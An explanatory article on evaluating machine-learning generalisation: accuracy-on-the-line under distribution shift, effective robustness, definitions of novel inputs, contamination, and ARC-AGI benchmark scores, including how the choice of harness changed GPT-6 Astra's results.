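A simple case shows why such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes whose examples form round, bell-shaped clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. Now suppose the shift multiplies $\mu$ by $a$, multiplies $\sigma$ by $c$ and adds to $\mu$ a vector of length $b$ in a random direction $\Delta$. If $A_P$ and $A_Q$ are the accuracies before and after, then

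$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P) + \frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term nearly vanishes. Every classifier then lies close to the same line, with slope $a/c$. If the slope is 0.7, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, and an accuracy of 99% falls to about 95%.

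The derivation also shows how accuracy can depart from the line. The last term is small only because the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to make that term large, and Miller and colleagues note that accuracy under attack does not follow the line. Ordinary models classify almost no attacked images correctly, however well they do on unaltered ones, while adversarially trained models still classify many correctly.

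The line is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, because a line fitted to models with accuracies from 35% to 83% can account for nearly all the variation among them and still leave differences of a point or more between two models with the same accuracy. The line also has to be found before anyone can use it, and held-out data alone could not have shown that 75% on ImageNet would become 63% on a rebuilt test.

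### Effective robustness

The line changes what counts as evidence that a training method makes models more robust. A method that raises shifted accuracy may have done so only by raising ordinary accuracy, as any better model would. Rohan Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as a model's height above the line,

$$\rho(f) = A_Q(f) - g(A_P(f)),$$

where $g$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for ordinary models. On ImageNetV2, a model with 75% on the old test and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of about 3 points. Earlier studies had found that many techniques meant to increase robustness, including adversarial training, brought no improvement over ordinary training on ImageNetV2 and similar natural shifts.

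*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes such as snow, makes a similar correction for ordinary accuracy. Larger versions of the DeiT3 network lost less accuracy under these changes than smaller ones. After the correction, however, the correlation between size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.36, so the benefit of size came from better ordinary accuracy.

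Effective robustness can mislead when reported alone. For example, a model on the two-class line with a slope of 0.7 might score 99% on ordinary data and 95% on shifted data. If it answers at random half the time, its scores fall to about 74.5% and 72.4%. The line predicts only 68% on shifted data for a model that scores 74.5% on ordinary data, so the model now has an effective robustness of more than 4 points, while the original has none. Miller and colleagues point out this trick and recommend publishing both accuracies alongside a plot of comparable models.

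### Shifts without a line

Another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of tissue, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue from a hospital that was missing from the training data and found no linear relationship between accuracy at the original hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one, so someone choosing a model by held-out accuracy could have picked a useless one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

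Adding independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images produced a weak fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This difference is a clue to the cause, and it agrees with the derivation above, which assumes that the shift scales the spread of the data equally in all directions. It doesn't explain the Camelyon17 result, whose cause remained unclear.

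Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse after a distribution shift. Many researchers who study distribution shift use held-out accuracy to choose which version of a model to keep. On such datasets, they discard the models that would do best after the shift before testing them on shifted data, so they can't detect this pattern.

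Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one way this can happen in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. It requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features, which are measurements irrelevant to the answer. A model can fit a wrong label only by giving weight to something that sets that example apart, and nuisance features work well for this. The extra weight may do little damage while those features keep their usual values, but it can cause many errors once a shift changes them. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers.

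### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

On many shifted tests, the models with the best ordinary accuracy also score highest, which is surprising if shortcuts are common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these tests are flawed because the shortcuts still work after the shift.

In the cow and camel example, the average of the background patches centres on $0.3y$ on ordinary photographs, and the background classifier beats the shape classifier by 99.87% to 95%. Suppose a new test comes from a drier country, where the grass is less green and the average centres on $0.2y$. The background classifier still wins, with 97.7%. Across many such models, those with higher ordinary accuracy would also have higher shifted accuracy, even though the best model ignores the animal. The shape classifier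 wins only if the background becomes much less informative or its correlation with the animal reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a condition of this kind for a valid test, and reports that benchmarks where the misleading correlation reverses do not show a strong linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

This is a good reason not to treat the line as proof that models have learned the right rule, but a weaker reason to dismiss the line as a practical guide. A test that reverses every shortcut will make models that use shortcuts look bad, but in practice cows do mostly stand on grass, and the satellite and wildlife tests reflect changes that users actually face. The right benchmark depends on whether its user wants to know how a model will do next year or what the model has learned.

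Average accuracy on a shifted test can also hide groups of examples on which the ranking of two models reverses. Suppose model A classifies 80% of 900 shifted images correctly and 60% of another 100, while model B scores 90% and 30%. B is more accurate overall, at 84% to A's 78%, but only half as accurate as A on the last 100. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches shifted tests for such groups. Any such search will find some groups by chance, so it matters that the images in a group have something recognisable in common, as the researchers say theirs do. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they also separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking hard images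 for evidence of shortcuts.

A text-classification experiment in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how much an average can hide. In the training data, a clue related to actors usually appeared with one of the labels. The experiment compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, which looks for a rule that works equally well across several training environments.

| Test texts | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
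|---|---|---|
| Clue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No clue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Clue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Simple average of the three | 73.4% | 70.4% |

Ordinary training has the higher average because it gains more where the clue helps than it loses where the clue misleads. The alternative scores more than four points lower on texts with no clue.

### Checking for a line without labels

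*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial test of whether a shift resembles the satellite images or Camelyon17. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other tends to follow one too. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a hospital with new scans can check whether agreement follows a line and, if it does, use that line to estimate accuracy on the scans before anyone labels them.

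This has the same weakness as Steinhardt's earlier method, since models that share a shortcut agree when they are wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares many ways of predicting shifted accuracy, found that current ones fail when the test groups differ in a strong misleading correlation. On groups without one, an agreement-based method's ranking of models correlated with their true ranking at between 0.68 and 0.92. *ALSA* (2025) describes a newer method whose average error stayed below 10 points on every dataset tested, but acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions.

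### What an extrapolation test assumes

That limit is a matter of logic, and it applies to extrapolation tests as well. Take the sequence 1, 2, 3. The obvious rule gives 4 next, but so many other rules fit that the next number could be anything. For any number $k$, the rule

$$f(x) = x + k(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

gives 1, 2 and 3 for the first three places and $4 + 6k$ for the fourth. If $k$ is 1, the next number is 10. The same holds for labels. Three unseen inputs with two possible labels each have eight possible sets of answers, and averaged over all eight, any model gets exactly half of its answers right. One model can extrapolate better than another only if some of those possibilities are more plausible than others.

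Held-out accuracy relies on the i.i.d. assumption, which a researcher can satisfy by splitting the data at random, but no procedure can ensure that a pattern continues beyond the data. If the numbers from 0 to 99 had come from a two-digit counter, "return x modulo 100" would be the right rule, and a test that counted 50 as wrong for an input of 250 would penalise the model for a reasonable guess. An extrapolation test therefore partly measures whether the model's rule matches the tester's assumptions.

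This matters least when the task's rules determine the answer. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi are the same for 12 disks as for three, and a 200-variable formula follows the same logic as the smaller ones NeuroSAT trained on. In other tasks, the assumptions have to come from outside the data. For the two diseases with equal early growth, epidemiologists use patient studies to estimate how long people stay infectious and social contact surveys to estimate how fast the disease spreads.

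Passing an extrapolation test doesn't identify a single rule either. A program that handles every number up to 999 might be using "return x modulo 1,000". The test has ruled out one wrong rule and left many others, though those may matter less in practice.

### Choosing between the tests

Held-out accuracy is a better test than extrapolation for a model that will keep receiving the same kind of input, such as a postcode reader used in the office where its training data came from. It estimates how accurate the model will be in use, with a known margin of error. It is also a reasonable first guide to which of several models will do best after a mild change in the input, provided that their scores are well apart and that tests on similar changes have shown a linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy after the change.

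An extrapolation test is more useful when held-out scores are close, when an expected change in conditions may break a shortcut, or when someone claims that a model has learned a general method. One larger number is enough for the modulo example, but real models usually need several tests, because a model trained with one random seed may do well on pixelated images and badly on low-contrast ones. If the model's training is underspecified, a result from one trained copy is also weak evidence about the next, so it is worth retraining with several seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, when a new version will replace the old one.

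Shortlisting methods by held-out accuracy and then choosing among them with a shifted test saves effort, but the cut-off for the shortlist has to be low. In the experiment by Stacey and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.60 on the held-out test would have kept both probes but eliminated the simple measure that outperformed them after the shift.

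## What counts as extrapolation when the training data is most of the web?

Selsam and colleagues knew that 200-variable problems were new to NeuroSAT because they had generated all its training problems themselves. Researchers who test GPT-6 Astra can't be as sure, because developers of large models rarely disclose their training data. Full disclosure would not remove this uncertainty. A search of the data can find copies of a test question (contamination), but even if it finds none, the data may still contain everything a model needs to answer the question.

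*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) mentions the task of solving an equation through a poem in Latin. Training data that covers much of the web includes equations and Latin verse, though perhaps never together, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that makes the task new. There are also too many such combinations to test them all. A task with six features that each take ten values has a million versions, and one with twelve such features has a trillion.

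Researchers use at least four definitions of a new input:

| An input is new if it | What a researcher needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lies outside the convex hull of the training points | All the training data, as numbers | Nearly every high-dimensional input qualifies |
| Is far from known data by a similarity measure | The data to measure from | Similar wording can hide a very different problem |
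| Dates from after the training cutoff | A reliable cutoff date | Recent questions can repeat old ideas |
| Requires an unfamiliar rule | Which rules the model has met | A right answer may come from another rule |

### Outside the convex hull

The convex hull of some points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. When each point is a single number, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest. If a model was trained on the numbers 0 to 99, then 250 is outside the hull, which matches the ordinary meaning of extrapolation.

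The match fails when each input has many measurements. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the hull of the training set. A point is outside the hull if some weighted sum of its measurements is higher than the same sum for every training point. A photograph has thousands of colour values that can be weighted in endless ways, so nearly every new photograph scores higher than all the training photographs on at least one weighted sum.

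Their argument includes a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points drawn at random from a ball, with every part of the ball equally likely. With $d$ measurements, a new example is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

examples. For 100 measurements, that is about 11 trillion. For the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is about $10^{459}$. Photographs are not spread evenly through a ball, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them, but it gives an idea of how quickly the requirement grows.

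By this definition, a model extrapolates whenever it labels an ordinary held-out photograph correctly, so the term no longer identifies anything unusual. The hull also contains images that most people would call strange, such as the average of a cow photograph and a camel photograph, which looks like a double exposure but lies inside the hull of any training set that contains both. Text adds another problem because words have no natural coordinates, so someone has to choose how to turn them into numbers.

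### Far from known data

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers can then measure how far apart two texts are. The cosine distance between lists $u$ and $v$ is

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (October 2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this distance to test how far the benefits of reinforcement learning extend. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts it to make correct answers more likely. The researchers encoded 44,785 problems, sorted them into three clusters and took the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster as a core training set. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on this set alone.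 They then divided the remaining problems into five equal groups by distance from the core and tested the models on 80 problems from each.

| Distance from the core set | Change in accuracy, 3-billion-parameter model | Change in accuracy, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
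| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of problems can hurt performance on distant ones. The evidence that gains shrink with distance is stronger than the evidence that they become losses. Both models' gains fell at every step, and five numbers in random order would do that only once in 120 times, though the second model isn't independent confirmation because both answered the same problems. The largest loss, however, amounts to only three problems, since each problem in a group of 80 is worth 1.25 points. If two equally good models differed on just three problems, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time.

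The study also measures distance from the 2,000 core problems, not from the web text that Qwen2.5 had already learned from, so a problem in the farthest fifth could have been common in that text. The study therefore measures how well the last stage of training carries over to other problems. Researchers can do this without knowing the rest of the training data, but the results can't show that any problem was new to the model.

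Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another encoder might draw different boundaries. An encoder can also fail to capture what makes a problem hard. The description of the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks is almost identical to the description with three, but the shortest solution takes 4,095 moves instead of seven.

### Later than the training cutoff

Researchers can show from dates alone that a question was not in the training data, as they can with the proofs of open Erdős problems. The question must have appeared after the model's training cutoff, and that cutoff has to cover every stage of training.

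However, a test released after a model's training cutoff may still resemble its training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a demonstration in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's cutoff. The game is a sequel, so the model may have learned from years of online advice about the original.

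Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning in people and machines, discusses this problem in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. She borrows the term "approximate retrieval" from Subbarao Kambhampati for cases where a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. A model can do this without having seen the exact question or having the general ability that the question is meant to test.

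Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that seeing the exact test questions in training can make little difference to a model's score. They trained one copy of the larger Qwen model on the training problems of GSM8K, the school-arithmetic benchmark, and another copy on the test problems themselves. The copies scored 91.7% and 91.9% on the test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, both scored 74.0%. The researchers infer that the training and test problems are so alike that it means little to call the test problems "unseen".

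That may be right, but reinforcement learning might also be a poor way to memorise answers. The model had already scored 88.4% on GSM8K without this training, and a reward for a correct final answer mostly reinforces solutions the model can already find. When the researchers used ordinary supervised training, which shows the model the answers, the copy trained on test problems did much better than the one trained on other problems.

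### Rules the model has not met

Under a stricter definition, a task is new only if it requires an unfamiliar rule. To test models on such tasks, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems around invented rules. The usual way to count the divisors of 12 is to factor it as $2^2 \times 3^1$, add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives $3 \times 2 = 6$. One rewritten problem tells the solver to add 3 and 2 instead, so the answer becomes 5. The model tested on this problem factored 12 correctly but still answered 6.

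The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on rewritten ones, and the smaller one scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 rewritten problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% solvable. Unclear problems therefore can't explain a drop of more than 30 points, but the students did not check whether Gemini's answers were correct, and the study reports no human scores. A model may also be able to apply a new rule but still fall back on the old one because the problem gives the new rule a familiar name.

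Mitchell and Martha Lewis included people in a similar test. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In a rearranged alphabet where "u" follows "s", the answer is "pqru". People solved problems with altered alphabets about as well as the originals, while GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse on the altered ones. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that the method is useful than that current systems have the same limit.

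### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is the best-known attempt to test systems on new rules on a large scale. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced it in a 2019 paper that defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase it by adding training data. If one program learns to play good chess from 100 games and another needs 100 million to play equally well, the first is better at learning.

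In simplified form, Chollet's measure gives a system credit on each task in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts the task, experience is what it learns from during practice, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that practice. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can calculate. ARC is a practical substitute that gives every solver only a few examples and is meant to rely on priors that everyone shares.

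According to Mitchell, Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 hidden. The puzzles draw on what he regards as nearly innate human knowledge, such as small numbers, simple geometry, and the idea that objects persist and move as wholes. Whether people are born with this knowledge is controversial, but it is clearly part of how they think.

The following puzzle is invented but has the same form. Language models receive the coloured grids as numbers, where 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red, 3 is green, 4 is yellow and 8 is light blue.

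```
Example 1       Example 2       Test
3 3 0 0 0       2 0 0 0 0       0 4 0 0 0
3 3 0 0 1       0 0 8 8 8       0 0 0 2 2
0 0 0 0 0       0 0 8 8 8       0 0 0 2 2

Output          Output          Output
3 3             8 8 8           ?
3 3             8 8 8
```

The rule "copy the largest shape" fits both examples, so the answer to the test is the red square. In the first example, the output is the green square without the blue cell, which would also fit "copy the green shape" or "copy the square". The second example rules out both, because it has no green and its light-blue shape is a rectangle.

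But "copy the shape with the highest colour number" also fits both examples, since 3 is higher than 1 and 8 is higher than 2. On the test grid, this rule wrongly copies the single yellow cell. If the test had shown a yellow square and one red cell, both rules would have given the right answer.

### Scores on three versions

Chollet's original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions, so a player must try actions to discover the rules and the goal.

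The scores in this table from July 2026 onwards come from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The earlier scores come from Mitchell, ARC Prize's review of its 2025 contest, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, early version | 87.5% | – | – |
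| November 2025 | Best contest entry | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | – | 0.37% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

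The contest entries ran on a small budget, about $0.20 per puzzle for the winner, while o3 cost nearly $5,000 per puzzle. The 24% therefore doesn't mean progress had stopped in 2025.

Success on the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%.

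Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also have a different meaning. When a model completes a level, its score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human benchmark scores 25%. At launch, according to The Decoder, this benchmark was the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time. People had solved all 135 games, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

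The launch scores below 1% still indicate that models failed to complete levels, not just that they played slowly. ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as a person, and a level completed at that limit earns 4%. Under that limit, a model that completed every level would have scored at least 4%.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software researchers use to run a model. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model the game state, passes the model's action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see on the next turn.

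In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, and gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

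OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is from the hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games with the official harness, so the public games were probably easier for it.

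When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

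| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two published figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores with each harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the reasoning setting at "none", the model with the adapter still scored 34 points above the best Standard result. The information the model could carry from one turn to the next evidently mattered more than how much it reasoned on each turn.

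TNW also found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The list of results could lead readers to make the same mistake, because it doesn't name the harness, and its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter run while its figure for GPT-5.6 matches the Standard one.

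According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks a harness may use general settings that are available to every customer, but may not contain knowledge about the benchmark. An earlier test with Duke University shows why. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had supplied knowledge that didn't help with the unfamiliar game.

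The Provider Adapter gives the model no information about the games, so the 99.9% is a better guide than the Standard score to whether Astra can work out new rules. Psychologists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. Mitchell gives the example of infants who may know that a hidden toy still exists but can't coordinate the movements to retrieve it. The Standard score could likewise be low because the model lost its earlier reasoning, even if it could work out the rules.

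The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies' models, because it gives all of them the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with no more help than this harness gives. It now publishes both kinds of score. With the adapter, testers can't see part of what the model carries forward.

### Is a high score evidence of extrapolation?

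ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for official scores, and players must discover how each one works, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. It also learned quickly. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Its notes contained compact descriptions of the rules, positions and plans. ARC Prize calls the result progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

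Counting actions measures only part of efficiency in Chollet's sense. The count includes the experience a player gains during a game but not what the player learned beforehand. A model may have practised on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, without using the actual test games. The benchmark's format was public before Anthropic developed the model, and such training could have taught it to explore, infer rules and correct mistakes. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but both explanations could be true, because practice might have improved the reasoning.

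A separate benchmark gives some evidence of practice. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern is consistent with training on the same genre of puzzle, but he can't tell what data Anthropic used, and two games are weak evidence.

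Practice of this kind would not make the scores worthless, since people who have played many puzzle games also learn new ones faster. But the scores would show only that the model can solve new problems of a familiar type, not that it can handle an unfamiliar type. The rise of three companies' models from below 1% to above 97% between March and November 2026 is consistent with either ability.

### Right answers from unintended rules

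A model can also give the right answer without finding the intended rule. Mitchell and her colleagues tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each focus on one idea, such as inside and outside. They asked o3, Claude and Gemini to produce the output grid and describe the rule in words.

When the models produced a correct grid, they also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the models' rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. At those rates, a model that got 80% of the grids right would get both the grid and the rule right on 56% of puzzles, while a person who got 70% of the grids right would get both right on 63%.

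In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 gave a rule that ignored orientation and didn't fit the examples, but happened to produce the correct grid. Gemini based its rule on a pattern in the numbers that stood for colours. The rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid, as "copy the shape with the highest colour number" would in the invented puzzle. People who saw the coloured grids could not have made this mistake.

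The rules that the models stated almost always matched the grids they produced, including the incorrect ones, which gives some reason to trust these descriptions. But they are not direct evidence of how a model reached its answer, and Mitchell calls them a first approximation. Accuracy alone can also make a model's grasp of the rules look worse than it is. When the models received the puzzles as images, they scored poorly, but Mitchell found that they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for example because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

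These results are for 2025 models on single-step puzzles. Lucky successes should be rarer in the ARC-AGI-3 games, because a player has to use what it has learned on several levels. A rule based on colour numbers would fail as soon as the largest shape had a low number, but it could work for a whole game if that never happened. Researchers would then have to read the model's reasoning to notice the error, as ARC Prize did for 160 games in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, when both models still scored below 1%.
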